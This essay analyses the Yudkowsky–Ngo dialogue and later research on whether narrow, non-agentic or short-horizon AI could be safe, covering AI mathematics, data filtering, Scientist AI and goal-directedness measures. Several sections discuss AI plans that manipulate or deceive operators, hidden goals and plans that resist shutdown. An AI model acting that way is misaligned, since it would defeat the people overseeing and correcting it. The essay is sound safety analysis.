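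Yudkowsky was careful to distinguish what is true of AI systems by default from what is necessary in every possible design. When Ngo described him as thinking that an AI able to solve very hard problems "will need to be able to" search in a general way, he objected that hardly anything is necessary across all possible designs. He later corrected a summary that called the search process "so general" to say that it is so general *by default*. The preface to *AGI Ruin* also takes no position on what is impossible in principle, so item 8 is probably the same claim about defaults, stated more bluntly.

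A claim about what happens by default depends on how much time people have to do something else. Yudkowsky expected that, even if things went well, too many groups would have AGI within three months to two years of the first one. A lab with thirty years might find a design that drives only red cars. His argument against narrow AI therefore rests partly on his forecast that time will be short.

He also allowed that builders might make a system that could drive blue cars but was aligned to refuse. This system wouldn't be weak in breadth. It would be safe because of its goals, and nothing else would stop it if its builders got those wrong.

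Paint makes no difference to driving, so the analogy assumes that chemistry and persuasion overlap almost completely. People disagree about how much they overlap. Cars and aeroplanes would be a fairer comparison. A good driver has some of what a pilot needs, such as quick reactions and a habit of looking ahead, but would still crash the plane. General skills like splitting a problem into parts or noticing a mistake can carry over from one subject to another. Facts about which proteins stick together, or about what makes a clerk reveal a password, have to be acquired as well. The analogy doesn't show how much of a dangerous ability consists of general skill and how much consists of facts like these.

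Yudkowsky did have some evidence. He had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that AI would need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 then turned out to handle many subjects with less specialized machinery than even Yudkowsky had expected. This counts against Hanson's view, but it is weaker evidence for the red-car argument, because GPT-3 was trained on text about all those subjects. It showed that one simple design could learn many domains when given data on each, but not that a system trained in one domain would also learn the others without such data.

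### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought humans were a misleading guide to AI. Evolution shaped our brains for surviving and competing with one another and hardly at all for science, so it isn't surprising that human scientists can also scheme. An AI trained on science would have the opposite history. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

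Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true "in a certain broad sense". But he thought that anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far the science could go without the rest. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this too, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything that sees can also hear. So ignorance of the mechanism doesn't seem to support either side.

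Ngo also raised what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes don't pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world again, and evolution favours children who can learn many kinds of things. A neural network keeps what it learned in training, so it has less need to be a good general learner. Yudkowsky called this a valid reason why humans generalize, and expected a theorem-prover built without such a bottleneck to become dangerous more slowly.

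Ngo also suggested that a less general AI might achieve a lot more if people filled in the gaps. Yudkowsky had observed that no animal digs up iron ore and smelts it to make itself better claws, however useful they would be, and took this as a sign of how much a creature misses without general learning. But animals don't have engineers to help them, and some things that are very hard to evolve, such as a spinning wheel, are trivial for a person to add. Yudkowsky didn't directly answer Ngo's suggestion.

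Help of this kind seems the most promising route to a useful narrow system, but it works only if people can supply the missing piece. They can run a laboratory, negotiate a contract or explain what a customer wants, but they can't supply an insight that nobody was close to having. Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act needs at least one such insight.

### An AI that knows only mathematics

Yudkowsky conceded most about mathematics. He imagined aliens offering an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory that he took to be only slightly beyond human reach. He thought it might then make sense to build a shallow mind that memorizes huge numbers of proof patterns by practising against itself, and uses memory and search in place of understanding. He wasn't sure this would work, but his views didn't rule it out. He also thought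 that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics, and about as bright as a dull person, probably wouldn't destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky stopped agreeing with Ngo over the idea of an AI that understands mathematics more *deeply* than people do. Human mathematicians reuse ways of thinking that evolved for dealing with tools and other people. Yudkowsky suspected that a mind with a deep grasp of proofs might have ways of thinking that also work on tools and people.

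He also stopped short of natural science, because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. An AI scientist would also have to model the real world to form hypotheses, and choose actions for their consequences to design experiments. He considered an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider, without having built or run it, more dangerous than one that does mathematics but less dangerous than one that does active science. He knew of no pivotal act that needed only that kind of analysis.

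He had guessed that the safer kind of AI mathematician would need something like AlphaZero around it to direct the search. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced a system much like this, called AlphaProof. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's training method and practised on statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. After people translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into formal language, AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six, scoring 28 of 42 points.

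A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points on the new olympiad problems. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI developed the model as a general-purpose reasoning system, though critics complained that the company disclosed little about its design or training data.

General models have since gone much further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, according to *AI in math* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch's own benchmark, FrontierMath, is a set of expert-level problems. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Models also submit only answers, not proofs, so a high score doesn't show that a model could justify its answers.

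Research results are a different kind of evidence. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model generated the arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release from an "internal frontier model". It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

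Much of this work still needs checking. Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some of the others may contain mistakes. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and has revised 14 more, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that it matches the original problem.

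Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between producing a proof that a machine can check and explaining it to people.

The strongest AI mathematicians now seem to be broad systems, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of defaults. Developers wanted an excellent mathematician, and the easiest one to build came with knowledge of people, computers and chemistry. Anyone who wants a mathematician that is weak in breadth would have to build a narrow one on purpose instead of using the best one available, and nobody knows how much weaker at mathematics it would be.

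But the red-car argument predicts that a system trained hard enough on mathematics alone would become good at other things. Language models don't test this directly, because they start with text on nearly every subject and get much of their training in reasoning later. AlphaZero's networks each learned a single game and became superhuman at it without picking up any other subject. Yudkowsky could reply that board games are too shallow to test his claim. That may be true, but it would leave the claim without a direct test.

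A company that already sells a general model has little financial reason to build a separate model for mathematics, even if the specialized model would be just as good. Broad systems are also not equally strong in every domain. According to Epoch AI, Astra's lead in mathematics doesn't extend to software engineering.

Developers can also pair a broad system with a narrow one. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had language models write proofs for open problems in Lean, because the models' unreliability limits their use in research. Lean filters out bad proofs, but the model that writes them is still broad.

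### What AlphaFold did and didn't settle

AlphaFold 2 is the strongest example of what narrow AI can do in science. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. He had argued in 2008 that superintelligences would solve the problem on their way to nanotechnology, and he says in *AGI Ruin* that people raise the objection less often now. He admitted to Ngo that he couldn't have predicted that a system with less than human general intelligence would solve it by 2021.

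This admission matters more than he seemed to think, because a problem he had used to illustrate the reach of superintelligence turned out not to need general intelligence. Someone could reasonably wonder which other problems on the way to a pivotal act don't need it either.

Ngo asked what separates protein folding from designing nanomachines, and Yudkowsky said their disagreement might depend on this question. He said that if the two tasks didn't differ in kind, people could perhaps build nanomachines safely with an AlphaFold 3 that was just as safe as AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe this, and thought anyone who could explain specifically why a nanoengineering AI doesn't exist yet would see that designing nanomachines requires different kinds of thinking, but he didn't give such an explanation himself.

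One difference is in the training data. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, but there is no such library of working nanofactories, and a million failed attempts to build one would cost too much, as item 11 of *AGI Ruin* points out. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules, which is useful to a designer, but it doesn't plan a factory.

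Narrow biological models can still be dangerous if people misuse them. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes both decisions as safeguards. Neither model understands people well enough to scheme against them, but someone using such a model to make a virus more harmful would supply that understanding.

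### The beaver that builds nanomachines

Yudkowsky compared the most ambitious kind of narrow AI to a beaver, which builds good dams with specialized abilities that it can't apply to anything else. He asked whether a superintelligent system might design nanomachines in the same way, without being able to learn across domains and without superhuman skill at understanding and manipulating people.

He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He said it would involve several subproblems that he didn't know how to solve, and that it wasn't the easiest way to get an AI that builds nanotechnology. He still called it one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could name in advance. In his version, gradient descent would combine vast numbers of shallow patterns into an engineer that understands its goal but never learns enough to see the bigger picture that includes humans. He refused to plan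 on this because he thought people whose best model predicts disaster shouldn't start counting on a particular miracle.

Yudkowsky allowed that even this system would be passively safe only in some respects. It couldn't trick a stranger into mixing chemicals, but it would become dangerous once its operators authorized it to build. If its design were wrong, the machines could kill everyone even if the system didn't know that people existed.

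Ngo suggested comparing the reward such an engineer would gain in training from modelling people with the reward it would gain from getting better at nanoengineering. If modelling people added almost no reward, training might never produce that ability. Yudkowsky answered that humans hadn't acquired nuclear engineering through rewards for nuclear engineering. That is a fair warning, but the evidence for it again comes only from the human lineage.

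### Keeping a subject out of a model

Builders could try to make a beaver by withholding knowledge from a more general system. Researchers have tested this with dangerous or specialized subjects. They usually filter the text before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then test how much further training, or fine-tuning, restores the missing knowledge.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could use the missing information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering had removed knowledge without comparably reducing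 the models' ability to learn, so a model with a search engine might soon find what was removed.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by filtering medical text out of the data and then alternating ordinary pretraining with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting such text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model on unseen medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also worsened predictions on the text they wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved with model size over the range they tested.

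Twenty times the cost is a real obstacle for someone with little money or data, but a rich developer or a capable AI with enough computing power could overcome it. The models can still learn. They are also tiny by current standards, and there is some reason to expect filtering to work better in larger ones. Rathi and Radford found in 2026 that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as models grew, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

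Medicine and biological weapons are also unusually easy to filter out of training data, because most of the relevant text is recognizable. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. It suggests that filtering can durably remove scientific knowledge but not a willingness to behave badly.

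Knowledge of people would be harder still to remove, because almost everything people write reveals something about what they want and believe. A builder could avoid the problem by training on molecules alone, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. But that system wouldn't understand a request in English, so people would have to specify the goal in some other form.

Yudkowsky saw a use for this kind of narrowing. He told Ngo that the first alignment solution anyone could deploy would probably be 98 per cent keeping the AI from thinking about unnecessary topics close to dangerous inventions, and 2 per cent getting it to think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills us.

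## Agency: whether a system pursues outcomes

An AI that understands people well might still be harmless if it isn't trying to bring anything about. Ngo proposed something like this early in the 2021 dialogue. He found it plausible that people would build AIs far better than humans at understanding the world but "significantly less agentic". He thought a system trained mostly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to act on their goals. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could handle a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

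Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 had little agency, but he thought this was because it relied on huge numbers of memorized shallow patterns. For the same reason, he doubted that larger versions would become AGI. He also rejected Ngo's distinction between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. He said that every output of an AI causes something to happen, even if a comment in the code describes the task as intellectual.

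### What counts as agency

In his summary of the first conversation, Ngo defined agency roughly as large-scale motivations plus the ability to pursue them over long timeframes. By this definition, a system that pursued one goal single-mindedly for an afternoon and then stopped would have little agency, but it could still do a lot of damage if it were good at hacking. Anyone who wants to know whether safety depends on pursuing outcomes at all, or only on pursuing them for a long time, has to separate the pursuit of outcomes from the planning horizon.

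Ngo (2020) divides agency into six abilities that a system can have to varying degrees. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses two broader conditions, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents fairly accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

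| Ngo's component | What it involves | A system with little of it | Closest condition in Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out | Strategic awareness |
| Planning | Considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones | A question-answerer that can only split questions into smaller ones | Agentic planning |
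| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows fixed rules | Agentic planning |
| Scale | Caring about effects that are far away or far in the future | A system that cares only about nearby events | None; objectives may be short-term |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards one plan | A person torn between two goals | None; many simpler systems may make up the agent |
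| Flexibility | Changing the plan when circumstances change | An insect that repeats a routine after it has stopped working | No separate condition |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, meets the condition for agentic planning because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. But its model covers only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. It pursues a win as hard as it can, so it is safe because of what it doesn't know and can't do, not because it lacks agency.

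A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Today's chatbots can discuss both questions at length. Carlsmith also requires that a system use this knowledge when it plans, which is much harder to check.

Neither account equates agency with danger. Ngo pointed out that a highly agentic AI might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to people, and that people might hand power to an AI that didn't seek it. He thought of agency as a set of abilities that training has to select for, not an automatic result of greater intelligence. But he saw a reason to expect such selection, because humans became intelligent by pursuing goals in an open-ended world, and developers may find that training AIs in a similar way works best.

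### The planner that carries nothing out

Ngo tried to separate intelligence from agency with a thought experiment about a system that makes better plans than any person but only writes them down. He asked why the system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognizes objects, without choosing them to bring about some result.

Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He uses "consequentialism" to mean selecting outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, whatever does the selecting. (The ethical theory of that name is different.) A plan is a path to an outcome, so anything that reliably finds good plans is consequentialist in his sense, including a mindless device like the outcome pump.

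Ngo then refined the example to one in which people describe a hypothetical situation and ask a planner how to achieve a given goal in it. The planner has to reason about consequences to answer, but unlike a true agent, it doesn't choose its words to achieve anything in the real world. Ngo later summarized his view by saying that a consequentialist has problem-solving skills, as this planner does, but also uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals.

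Yudkowsky accepted that the idea of a system that cares only about imagined situations is coherent, and that such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He wasn't sure that training would produce one. Evolution selected animals for reproductive success without making them care explicitly about it, and training a system to plan for imagined situations might likewise fail to make it care only about those situations. Even if training succeeded, a text that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imagined situation might do the same to real readers.

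Yudkowsky then asked Ngo to imagine giving the planner a description of the actual world. The planner, itself unchanged, would then produce powerful plans for reality. Soares, the moderator, thought some readers would still see a difference, because the planner describes plans and doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing. A shell is a program for giving a computer commands, and a single line can send one program's output to another program that acts on it.

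Developers now build software agents in much this way. A language model produces text, and a fairly short program treats some of that text as commands, runs them and gives the model the results. Yudkowsky was right that little code separates a system that describes actions from one that takes them. So if the plans are dangerous, the planner isn't passively safe, because it stays safe only if everyone who has it refrains from adding that code.

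However, adding a line of code doesn't give the planner a hidden goal. The resulting agent pursues whatever goal someone typed in, so it is dangerous if that person is malicious or describes the goal badly. An AI that already has its own aims can mislead people before anyone connects it to anything. Either could cause a catastrophe, but a lab that trusted its staff and could inspect plans before using them would be much better off with the planner.

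Ngo also suggested limiting the planner to a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that printed a high-level plan for saving the world, since the plan could just be for Ngo to go and save it. He said the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan. People would only need the AI for a plan they couldn't have thought of themselves, and to come up with one, the AI would have to understand many complicated things in the real world.

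This makes the length of the plan mostly irrelevant, but it doesn't show that everything hard to find is hard for the same reason. A new drug's formula can be short but very hard to discover, and the difficulty may be entirely chemical. Yudkowsky's reply depends on his belief that no discovery of that kind would stop the AI race.

### Consequentialism in the plan

Soares restated the argument in his notes on the dialogue, under the heading "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He began by observing that saving the world looks difficult, since people could just get started if a few simple actions were enough. A plan that works therefore presumably contains a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes.

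Soares gives the example of a plan for getting rich by founding a company. Most such plans fail, but he imagines one that would succeed virtually every time anybody followed it. Competitors will act differently each time, so the plan can't be just a fixed list of steps. It has to include ways of noticing and responding to what they do, perhaps by analysing their psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. These corrections keep the plan on target when something gets in the way. Soares thinks such a plan is frightening regardless of who or what wrote it.

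Soares connects this to coherence, meaning that the parts of a plan don't work against one another. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing. A plan that avoids all such waste looks as if it follows a single consistent set of preferences. Soares compares coherence to the way photons line up in a laser. GPT-3's plans for saving the world, by contrast, would be vague, or full of steps that are impossible or work against one another. The argument still applies if an AI and a person revise the plan as they go, because he counts the whole process of acting, seeing what happens and planning again as a plan.

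The laser analogy explains why Soares and Yudkowsky expect trouble shutting an AI down. A beam that can hit a distant target through fog and around mirrors must have ways to refocus and redirect itself. An operator who tries to stop or change the plan is another obstacle to it, like the fog or the mirrors. The builders therefore need a system that overcomes almost every obstacle but still lets them intervene. Soares doesn't call this impossible, but he doesn't expect it to happen by default.

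His argument does show that a plan isn't safe just because no agent wrote it. But a plan can correct for some obstacles and not others. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox responded to the disease wherever it appeared, by sending workers to look for new outbreaks and vaccinate the people around each one. It ended natural transmission in 1977 and so forced history into a very narrow range of outcomes. Yet its ability to contain a virus was little help in resisting its funders, and nothing in the campaign would have stopped them from cancelling it.

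A plan to end the acute risk period would be less reassuring, because its obstacles are mostly people, namely developers who want to continue and governments that may support them. Methods for overcoming those people would probably also work on the plan's own operators. This red-car argument is more convincing here than it was for chemistry and persuasion, because a rival lab and the operator's lab employ much the same kind of people. It applies less to acts that need no cooperation and leave opponents no time to respond, though finding such an act may take a more powerful system.

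Ngo also wondered whether an AI could follow rules instead of pursuing results. He thought obedience might be as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, books of regulations are so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. The world is complicated, so rules that reliably produced a good result would have to cover an unmanageable number of situations. Ngo agreed that rules can't simply replace reasoning about consequences. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, commented that people still sensibly prefer others to follow rules, because rule-followers are easier to predict, even though they get less done. That tradeoff is good for most purposes, but an AI that lost much competence couldn't carry out a weak pivotal act.

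### From a powerful plan to a hostile one

Soares said explicitly that the mathematics of coherence does not determine what a plan is aimed at, so showing that a powerful plan is aimed against us requires another argument.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalized conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives one such argument. In its example, people ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Suppose someone listed every possible plan in order of how likely it was to work. Nearly all would fail. Most of those that worked would involve acquiring resources and power, and because human values are complicated, most ways of doing that would violate them. People could read the plans and reject the bad ones, but they might have to reject an enormous number before reaching a good one, and they might not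 recognize the bad ones.

As with the quantilizer, the chance of a harmful plan depends on the distribution the system draws plans from, and nobody draws them evenly from the set of all possible plans. A system that starts from what people write will mostly suggest things that people might do, so the counting argument is weaker for it. The argument gets stronger as the search moves away from ordinary human plans, and the search would have to move away from them to find an act that people can't already carry out.

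Ngo replied in the comments by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess to founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same form, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. So the form of the argument can't show which tasks are dangerous. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

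Other commenters doubted that even chess was safe. One imagined an oracle looking for the surest way to win. It might recommend asking the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, to hint that the player knows about an affair and get him to lose on purpose. Ngo granted that more agentic systems would do better at such tasks, but said they weren't necessary, since ordinary chess programs already beat grandmasters by searching for moves.

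Ngo was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be. Humans took over the world before proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he hoped that AIs trained on science would do important research well before they became good at seizing power. He expected this comparison to stop being useful once AIs were so capable that even their weaker skills were enough for a takeover. It is a reasonable way to state the disagreement, though it leaves open which task would come first for a pivotal act.

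Ngo had asked Yudkowsky a similar question, whether people could train a system that could plan and do research beyond human ability but spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that the AI wouldn't divide its thinking into a part people consider good and a part they consider bad. For a machine that outputs whatever leads to more paperclips, making paperclips and deceiving the engineers are different outputs with the same result. He added that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that to be safe, the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought.

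Yudkowsky is right that a small share of time is no protection in itself. One per cent of a year is more than three and a half days, and a fast machine can do a lot of thinking in that time. But Ngo was asking what training would make the system good at, and time spent on a task doesn't guarantee skill at it. Someone who spends 1 per cent of their working life on chess is usually easy to beat. Yudkowsky's answer assumes that a system brilliant at the main task would also be brilliant at the other task.

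Whether it would learn to manipulate its readers at all depends partly on how training scores its plans. Two possible scores are

P(goal reached | people carry out the plan)

P(goal reached | people read the plan)

The upper score gives a plan no credit for persuading its readers, because it assumes that they will follow it. The lower score rewards persuasion, since a plan that everyone ignores achieves nothing. A third option, scoring plans by how highly people rate them, rewards anything that raises the ratings, including flattery and deception. A developer would prefer the upper score, although it could still reward a plan that involves manipulating people other than its readers.

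Calculating that score requires someone to forecast honestly what plans for ending the AI race would do, because nobody can try out thousands of them. As with red cars, Yudkowsky claimed only that the training methods people would come up with first wouldn't produce the 99-to-1 split.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a forecaster of this kind, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more intelligent AIs safely.

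The Scientist AI paper mentions other ways to weaken an AI, including narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and shortening its planning horizon. Scientist AI is meant to keep broad knowledge and great intelligence and give up only agency, which makes it close to what Ngo had in mind.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the central component, the Predictor, in more detail. Its job is to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that one gets by starting from prior beliefs and updating them on evidence:

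Q(answer | question) ≈ P(answer | question, data)

*Q* is what the Predictor says and *P* is the ideal answer. An honest Predictor can be wrong, because its data may be poor or its computation limited. It is honest as long as it doesn't slant its answers to influence what happens next.

Two features of the design are supposed to keep it that way. The first is how the training data presents text. A language model that reads many characters pleading for their lives may learn to plead for its own. The Predictor's data would instead record that a certain person wrote certain words on a certain date, so the Predictor would learn to explain the pleading rather than imitate it. The data would reserve plain statements of fact for things like measurements and proofs.

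The other feature, consequence-invariance, means that training chooses between possible Predictors without rewarding them for what happens after someone uses their answers. Common methods, by contrast, reward a chatbot for answers that people like, which gives it an incentive to tell people what they want to hear. The Predictor would lack that incentive because people's reactions to its answers would not affect its training.

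The 2025 proposal adds a safeguard for questions where publishing a forecast could change the result, such as who will win an election. The AI could answer as if it didn't exist, or as if its answer had no effect on the world, so that it couldn't make a prediction true by announcing it.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that few possible Predictors do this, and that training does not directly favor those that do. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a catastrophe required thirty independent errors, each with an even chance of leaning the wrong way, the probability of all thirty doing so would be 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

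The proof depends on its assumptions, and the hardest one to accept is that the errors have no common cause. A single hidden goal could produce all thirty errors at once. The paper argues that training gives such a goal no direct support, so it could arise only by accident. But Carlsmith suggests that a sophisticated predictor might do better if it planned what to pay attention to and which lines of reasoning to follow, so very strong training for accuracy might produce unintended planning. Planning how to think is still very different from planning how to change the world, but nobody has trained a highly capable Predictor of this kind and examined its internal workings.

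In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also mentioned proposals for a pivotal act that consists entirely of predicting text. He said that someone who gets general abilities by predicting what a deep, agentic reasoner would write hasn't avoided anything. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their Predictor treats such writing as evidence about its writer. But the Predictor must still be able to work out what a brilliant strategist would do, and a user can ask it to do so.

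The design also allows agency outside the Predictor. A separate program, the scaffold, can query the Predictor and use the answers to choose actions. If the scaffold generates a million plans, queries the Predictor for each plan's chance of success and picks the best, the combination is an agent, although the Predictor only answers questions. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a company run by several AIs is trying to make money even though none of the individual AIs is. One AI proposes plans, another predicts earnings and a third checks whether people would find the plans legal and ethical.

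Bengio's group accepts this and wants to keep the agency in code that people can read, with the Predictor as a guardrail. Before the scaffold releases an answer or an action, the Predictor estimates the risk of harm and compares it with the risk of doing nothing. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an action would raise the risk from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the odds go up about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the action.

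During an AI race, this comparison could have the odd effect of permitting a drastic act. If doing nothing carried a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe and the act carried 20 per cent, the guardrail would allow it. Whether that is good depends on how the designers define harm and how accurate the two estimates are, and the designers would not get a second attempt if they were wrong.

*AI Safety* (2026) places the Predictor inside a larger set of protections. When a software agent proposes installing a patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, while separate verification and operational controls would run their own checks. The Predictor might be passively safe, since it would have no aims of its own, but the whole arrangement would not be, because people have to keep the checks working.

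The work so far is mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues state what the process for labelling the training data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Their safety result does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. They also judge danger by what the available evidence could reveal, so the result would not cover a hazard that the data give no hint of.

Even a perfect Scientist AI wouldn't be a pivotal act by itself. A guardrail protects people only from agents whose developers install it, and the careless lab in Yudkowsky's scenario wouldn't install one. Scientist AI might help researchers solve alignment, which could satisfy Arbital's broader definition, but they would still need some way to stop everyone else from building unsafe AI.

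### Measuring goal-directedness

Developers who rely on an AI's lack of agency for safety need to be able to tell how much agency the AI has. Capability tests don't show this, because a system that fails a task may lack the skill or may not be pursuing the outcome.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mathematical measure of how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, one can predict every choice by assuming that it wants cheese, and the score is one bit per choice. If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits. If it goes there half the time, the score is zero.

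A system also scores zero for any outcome it can't influence. Ngo's planner therefore has no goal-directedness towards the outcomes its plans describe while nobody acts on them. Once someone adds the line of code that carries out the plans, its score can become high, though nothing inside the planner has changed. Yudkowsky would probably like this result. On this measure, goal-directedness depends on both the system and its surroundings, so developers can't measure it once in the laboratory and assume it will stay the same.

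A mouse that desperately wants cheese but has a poor sense of smell gets a low score, so the measure partly reflects ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tried to remove this effect in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave language models tasks with toy blocks, such as building a tall tower when every measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong. They also tested the necessary skills separately, including measuring the blocks and choosing which to use, and estimated how well each model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully.

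The score compares a model's actual result with the result estimated for full use of its skills. If random choices would earn 20 points, full use of its skills would earn 80, and the model actually earns 65, it has gained 45 of the 60 possible points above random and scores 0.75. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their task performance, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect.

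This supports Ngo's view that a system can have an ability without a matching tendency to use it, at least for language models from early 2025 or earlier. But the experiment measured how hard the models worked on a goal they were given. A model that had a different, hidden goal might put less effort into the tower, and it would then score as less goal-directed.

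## Planning horizon

An AI that pursues outcomes might still be safe if it looked only a short way ahead. Someone who cares about nothing beyond tomorrow's exam might steal the answers tonight, but they won't spend ten years getting onto the examination board. Builders could try to weaken an AI by shortening its planning horizon. But people use "horizon" for three different quantities, and shortening one can leave the others unchanged.

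### Three horizons

The task horizon is the length of task a system can complete, which researchers usually measure by how long the task would take a skilled person. The objective horizon is how far into the future a system's objective counts consequences. The coherence horizon is how long a system can keep working before it loses track of what it is doing. Each system in this table has only one long horizon.

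| System | Task horizon | Objective horizon | Coherence horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding model that writes a day's worth of software in five minutes, aims only to pass today's tests and loses the thread after ten minutes | Long | Short | Short |
| A forestry program that takes one second to choose the trees that will be worth most in 80 years | Short | Long | Short |
| A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees for 30 years | Short | Short | Long |

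A forester with a spreadsheet could do the forestry program's calculation in perhaps an hour, so the task is short even though the calculation covers the next 80 years. The thermostat always keeps its target but responds only to the present temperature.

The three horizons aren't completely independent. The coding model needs little coherence because it works much faster than a person. If the system itself has to work on a job for a month, it has to stay coherent that long, unless people keep track of the job or written notes record its progress.

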